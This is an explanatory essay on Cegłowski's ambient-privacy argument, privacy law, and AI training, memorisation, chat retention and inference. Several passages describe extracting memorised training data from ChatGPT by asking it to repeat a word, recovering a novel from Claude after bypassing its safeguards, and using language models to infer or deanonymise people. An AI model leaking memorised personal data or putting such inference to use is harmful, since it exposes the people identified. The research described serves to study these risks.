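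Maryland's current law is stricter about collection. Under the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026, companies may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer has asked for, a principle called data minimisation. For sensitive data, such as health information, the collection must be strictly necessary, and companies may not sell the data even if the consumer agrees. Cegłowski proposed nothing this strong, but Maryland sets no general deadline in months for deleting behavioural data.

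Much depends on what "reasonably necessary" means, because a company could call its product a personalised feed and argue that it needs to know nearly everything about its users. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, in the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021), warns that general duties of this kind invite "death by a thousand cuts" unless lawmakers add concrete limits. She would rather borrow from product safety and banking law. People trust an office chair not to collapse, she says, but after an accident, discussing manufacturing specifications is more useful than discussing trust. She wants regulators to set design requirements for data systems, and to audit and stress-test those systems as they do banks. She also doubts that ordinary fines can control the largest companies, because the FTC's record $5 billion penalty against Facebook amounted to about a month's earnings.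 She would make lawbreakers give up the profits from their violations. An expiry date is the kind of concrete rule she has in mind, since an auditor can check whether a company still has last year's location records.

In mid-2026, the United States had no general federal privacy law. IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026) reports that the Republican-backed SECURE Data Act would replace 22 state laws with one national standard. At a House hearing in June, supporters said uniform rules would help small businesses, and critics said the bill would weaken stronger state protections such as California's. It would presumably displace Maryland's as well. According to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*, opponents also argued the bill favoured companies over consumers.

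Congress has been more active on children's privacy. In June, leading House members agreed on a children's internet safety bill with provisions on privacy and data brokers (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026). On 1 September, a House subcommittee set aside a ban on social media for children and instead advanced a bill that relies on parental consent (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026).

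### The pandemic database

In *We Need A Massive Surveillance Program*, published on 23 March 2020, nine months after his essay, Cegłowski proposed that technology companies pool their phone location data in a national database to fight the coronavirus. This sounds like the opposite of the essay's position. Health authorities could use the database to trace an infected person's contacts and enforce quarantine. People could opt out only by not carrying a phone. Congress would have to loosen medical privacy law, override California's privacy law and protect the companies from lawsuits.

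In return, the same legislation would include lasting privacy guarantees, and the database would operate for a fixed period and only to contain the epidemic. Cegłowski said he was typing "through gritted teeth", but he thought it would be shameful not to use the data to save lives when companies were already using it to sell skin cream. He compared the plan to letting firefighters break down a door, which people accept because the law protects their homes the rest of the time.

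The plan is more consistent with the earlier essay than it looks. In 2019 Cegłowski wanted people to decide about surveillance together, through law, and adopting a compulsory programme with a legal purpose and an end date would be such a decision. Environmental law makes similar exceptions in emergencies. The plan also fits his Senate proposals, because contact tracing needs only the past several days of location data, which companies would still have under a three-month expiry rule.

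The proposal fits less well with his larger fears. If surveillance may destroy a people's ability to govern itself, giving a federal agency data on the whole country's movements is a very large gamble, especially when he also believed that "the worst people are in power". He knew that emergency powers tend to become permanent, as he said they had after the attacks of September 2001, and hoped that the privacy guarantees would prevent this. A strict ban on collecting location data would also have left no data to pool. This makes the proposal a strong example for Thierer, because a leading critic of data collection had found an unplanned and possibly life-saving use for data that companies had gathered to sell advertisements.

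It is unclear whether the database would have saved many lives. Cegłowski described the location data as precise to within a few metres, but two people a few metres apart may be sharing a table or sitting on opposite sides of a wall, so the database might have sent many healthy people into quarantine. It was never tested, because Congress did not take up his bargain, and the companies kept their data without giving the lasting privacy guarantees he had wanted in exchange.

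## What does the argument imply for AI systems that depend on personal data?

*The New Wilderness* mentions machine learning only once, when Cegłowski asks what it means for algorithms to manipulate people from an early age. In a longer discussion, an addendum to his Senate testimony published on Idle Words, he wrote that machine learning has "a voracious appetite for data and computing power", which favours large firms and pushes them to collect as much as they can. He added that it lets companies infer facts people never disclosed and hides the link between the data used to build a system and what the system does. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, he had dismissed the fear of an all-powerful AI as a kind of religion, but warned that belief in AI encourages companies to keep as much data as possible.

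Cegłowski seems to have written nothing about AI and privacy since 2020, so anyone who applies his argument to chatbots is extending it. The three newest posts on his site, dated February 2025 to March 2026, are about spaceflight, and one of them, *new martian writing* (2026), advertises a newsletter drawn from five years of notes on Mars.

Cegłowski's argument doesn't automatically extend to chatbots, because he defined ambient privacy in terms of people's everyday interactions with one another. Someone who types a question into a chatbot also knows that a company will receive it. But people used to ask friends many of these questions, and the friends didn't keep a transcript. not-ship's *ai could mean the death of anonymity* cites a 2025 study in which nearly half of ChatGPT users had discussed health with it and more than a third had discussed their finances.

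### What a model remembers

In the addendum, Cegłowski wrongly claimed that nobody can run a trained model backwards to recover its training data or "untrain" it so that it forgets part of what it learned.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began printing passages from its training data. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Models memorise text best when it appears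 many times in the training data, so a famous novel is much easier to recover than something a user typed once.

The claim about forgetting was too strong even in 2019, because computer scientists had published a method for making models forget data in 2015. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) describes how to split the training data into parts and train a separate model on each. To delete one person's record, a developer retrains only the model that saw it. On one data set this was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch, and on another it was 2.45 times faster. This method does remove the record, but the developer has to plan for it before training begins.

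Researchers have also tried to adjust large language models after training so that they stop producing unwanted material, with poor results. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined methods that try to preserve the rest of a model's abilities. On average, the treated models still held 21% of the material the methods were meant to remove. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory. The Federal Trade Commission has used a cruder method, making three companies delete both the personal data they misused and the algorithms they trained on it, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

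These corrections mostly support Cegłowski's case. A model can hold parts of its training data as a lasting record, and removing them is difficult. The corrections also expose a gap in his proposal for expiry dates on data. A company could train a model on people's clicks in the second month, delete the clicks in the third, and keep what the model had learned.

### Training on posts and chats

King and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They read 28 documents and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its chatbot. Anthropic was an exception until September 2025, when it switched from opt-in to opt-out. Business customers usually get the opposite default, so a lawyer's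 chats at work may stay out of training automatically, while at home she has to opt out.

An opt-out is a weaker form of consent than a cookie banner, since silence counts as agreement. It also protects only the person who opts out. A woman who has never used a chatbot may still appear in her brother's questions about her divorce. Microsoft was the only company whose policies described removing names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from chats before training, and removing them would still leave the story of her divorce in the chat.

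In May 2025, Meta began training AI on adult Europeans' public posts and their questions to its AI assistant. It relied on the GDPR's legitimate interests ground, which does not require consent. A higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. People could object through a form, but Meta warned that it might still use information about them that others had posted.

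In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that the GDPR's "legitimate interest" ground could cover AI training. The board also refused to assume that a trained model is anonymous, and left regulators to decide case by case. That partly answers whether the GDPR applies to models at all, which Cegłowski had called unclear.

The European Commission wants to give developers a more secure legal basis for using personal data in AI. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would state in the GDPR that they may rely on legitimate interests, and would give people an unconditional right to object. The package needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, and was still a controversial proposal when Kyi, Gölz and colleagues discussed it in *From Clicks to Consensus* (April 2026). That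 right to object would be stronger than the present one, but each person would still have to find out about the training and act alone.

### Stored conversations

Companies keep chats for very different lengths of time. King and colleagues found that Google's default was 18 months. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. All six companies appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

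A court can order an AI company to keep its users' chats and hand them over, as happened to OpenAI in a copyright suit. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve conversations that users had deleted. On 7 November she ordered it to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The plaintiffs had a decent reason to ask, because the chats might show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Wang thought removing identifying details and restricting who could see the chats gave users enough protection, and a district judge upheld her order in January 2026.

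The court took data privacy seriously, but the people who had typed the conversations had no say, and removing their names didn't hide what they had written. An expiry date would have protected them better. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so a three-month limit would have deleted all of it before the preservation order, unless the lawsuit had already obliged OpenAI to keep it.

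Schneier's *Entries Tagged "data collection"* reproduces a profile that a chatbot wrote by summarising one user's conversations from June 2024 to April 2025. The profile gives an idea of what a chat history reveals. It listed the user's programming languages, cloud providers, plans for subscription billing and worries about slow software. A business rival might well pay for this list, even though few people would hide any single fact on it.

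Advertising gives companies another reason to study chats. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Copilot have introduced ads, which creates an incentive to track what users do before and after seeing one. Cegłowski's claim that Google and Facebook cannot function without surveillance fits a chatbot funded by targeted advertising much better than one funded by subscriptions.

### Reading what was already there

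Cegłowski wrote that recording something once took special effort. Until recently, reading the records did too. In the podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie gives the example of FinCEN, the US Treasury office that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity. It gets roughly four million reports a year and reads almost none of them. If software read them all, the government would have collected nothing new, but millions of bank customers would no longer be protected by being too uninteresting to look up.

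AI can also infer personal facts from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 Reddit comments and asked it to guess facts such as where the writers lived and what they earned. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. In their best result, the system found 68% of the true matches, compared with almost none for the best older method, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct.

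Governments can use such tools on data that companies gathered for other reasons. Cegłowski told the Senate about Xinjiang in western China, where a police system monitored people's movements, electricity use, phone apps and places of worship, and models sorted people into 36 categories of suspect. He said the system relied on the same commercial technology that Americans use to sell advertising.

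A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 was partly about this kind of analysis. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for every lawful use, and said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

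The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. OpenAI made an agreement with the department and soon amended it to rule out deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal. In a post quoted by misaligned bits' *Privacy?*, she wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight was among the lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

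These limits were contract terms, which a later contract could drop. Cegłowski wants people to settle such questions through law. His proposed expiry dates would also help, since the government can't buy location records that no longer exist.

### How much can AI really infer?

If AI can infer anything from any data, rules that protect special kinds of data seem pointless. Cegłowski came close to saying this when he told the Senate that inference raised troubling questions about having "any categories of protected data at all". Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue against this conclusion in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. They think many of the most striking results of AI inference suffer from what they call conceptual overfitting, in which developers force a complicated concept, such as depression or political belief, to fit whatever data they can easily get.

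One example is the Instagram study that Cegłowski cited. The researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, divided them into depressed and healthy groups by their answers, and trained a model to tell the groups apart from the colours of their photos. Doctors use such questionnaires alongside interviews, examinations and medical history. Predicting the questionnaire result doesn't show that a model can match a doctor's diagnosis, so Cegłowski was too quick to tell senators that the software had outperformed doctors.

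This criticism is stronger against claims about depression than against claims about identity. When software links two accounts, checking whether they belong to the same person doesn't require a theory of the mind. A poor inference can also do harm. If an insurer wrongly decides that someone is depressed, she may pay more for her policy, and the mistake doesn't give her any more privacy.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI creates serious problems for rules based only on the type of data. They would keep data types in the rules and also regulate who the data is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what conditions. American medical privacy law already does some of this. A patient can properly share her symptoms with her doctor, but that doesn't entitle an advertiser to them, even if the advertiser could guess them from her shopping.

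Cegłowski had asked for something similar in his testimony, where he said that regulation must cover how companies use data and algorithms as well as what they collect. The approach fits the essay less well, because a rule about proper uses might allow a microphone in a library if the recordings reached only the right people, and Cegłowski objects to having the microphone there at all.

### What restrictions would cost

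Language models have improved partly because developers trained them on more text, so a strict limit on training data could make them worse. Such a limit could also make them less representative. Kyi and colleagues point out that people who refuse tracking probably differ from those who accept it, and the same may be true of people who refuse to let their data be used for training.

Still, useful AI doesn't always depend on data that people never meant to give. AlphaFold, whose developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed to a public database since 1971. The comparison is limited because protein structures aren't personal data. Anthropic's old policy is better evidence, because the company had built a leading chatbot while training on consumers' chats only if they opted in. Using everyone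 else's chats by default was evidently not essential, although the company presumably changed the policy because it expected the extra chats to help.

Cegłowski warned that privacy law can protect large companies from competition. He told the Senate that the GDPR had strengthened Google and Facebook and hurt smaller advertising firms, partly because complying was expensive. AI rules could have the same effect. According to King and colleagues, more websites are blocking the programs that collect text for training, and developers have begun to pay for licences. A new ban on such collection would not affect models that large developers have already trained. It would also make chats with ChatGPT, which had 700 million users in August 2025, more valuable to OpenAI. Requiring companies to get consumers' agreement before training on their chats would do less to protect the largest firms, because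 start-ups have few chats to train on anyway.

### Deciding together

Some proposals would give individuals better tools for managing their data. An essay Schneier posted in December 2025, under *Entries Tagged "data privacy"*, suggests that people keep their personal data in a store separate from any AI system, where they could see and correct what an assistant uses. This would help people with their own assistants, but not with what a brother says about them in his chats. Cegłowski thinks that telling people they own their data is "just another way of disempowering them", and complains that the law gives people no way to decide collectively about surveillance.

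Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, which resemble the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage. A regulator or company asks for permission to use data for a particular purpose. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, usually 10,000 to 30,000 people in existing assemblies. They then hold a lottery among those who volunteer to choose perhaps 30 to 200 members who match the population's make-up. A consent assembly might also balance people who care a lot about privacy with people who don't. Members hear from companies, lawyers and independent experts, discuss the request in small groups, and then accept it, accept it with conditions or refuse it. If the technology or the law changes, a new assembly meets.

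One of their two imagined cases concerns AI training. A start-up offers to buy photos that people have uploaded to several online platforms. The users had agreed to let the platforms share data with third parties, but could not have foreseen generative AI when they agreed. Many of the photos also show people who never had an account. The platforms fear legal trouble and ask for an assembly, which includes users and non-users. A separate assembly of women and racialised people meets because AI systems have harmed these groups. After questioning the companies, the main assembly refuses the offer on the grounds that the original consent did not cover this use. The start-up may ask again about photos uploaded after people knew that generative AI existed.

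Nobody has tested the proposal. Kyi and colleagues wrote the refusal themselves, so it isn't evidence of how real members would vote after a persuasive presentation from the start-up. They acknowledge that assemblies would be slow, that companies might try to manipulate them, and that individuals would lose some control. The GDPR is also an obstacle, because it requires specific consent from each person. Kyi and colleagues suggest that assemblies might begin by recommending default settings, which individuals could change.

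Their voting rule needs more work. They suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support, whether for or against. That may be realistic, since in one study of citizens' assemblies three quarters of proposals won more than 90% agreement. But if an assembly splits 60 to 40 against the start-up, it makes no recommendation, and the result depends on the default. The photos stay where they are if companies need an assembly's approval, but if companies need only the absence of a refusal, the sale goes ahead against the wishes of most members.

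Kyi and colleagues would also let individuals opt out of an assembly's decision. This is a sensible protection for someone who disagrees with the majority, but if the assembly had said yes to the start-up, a person who opted out would still appear in her friends' photos.
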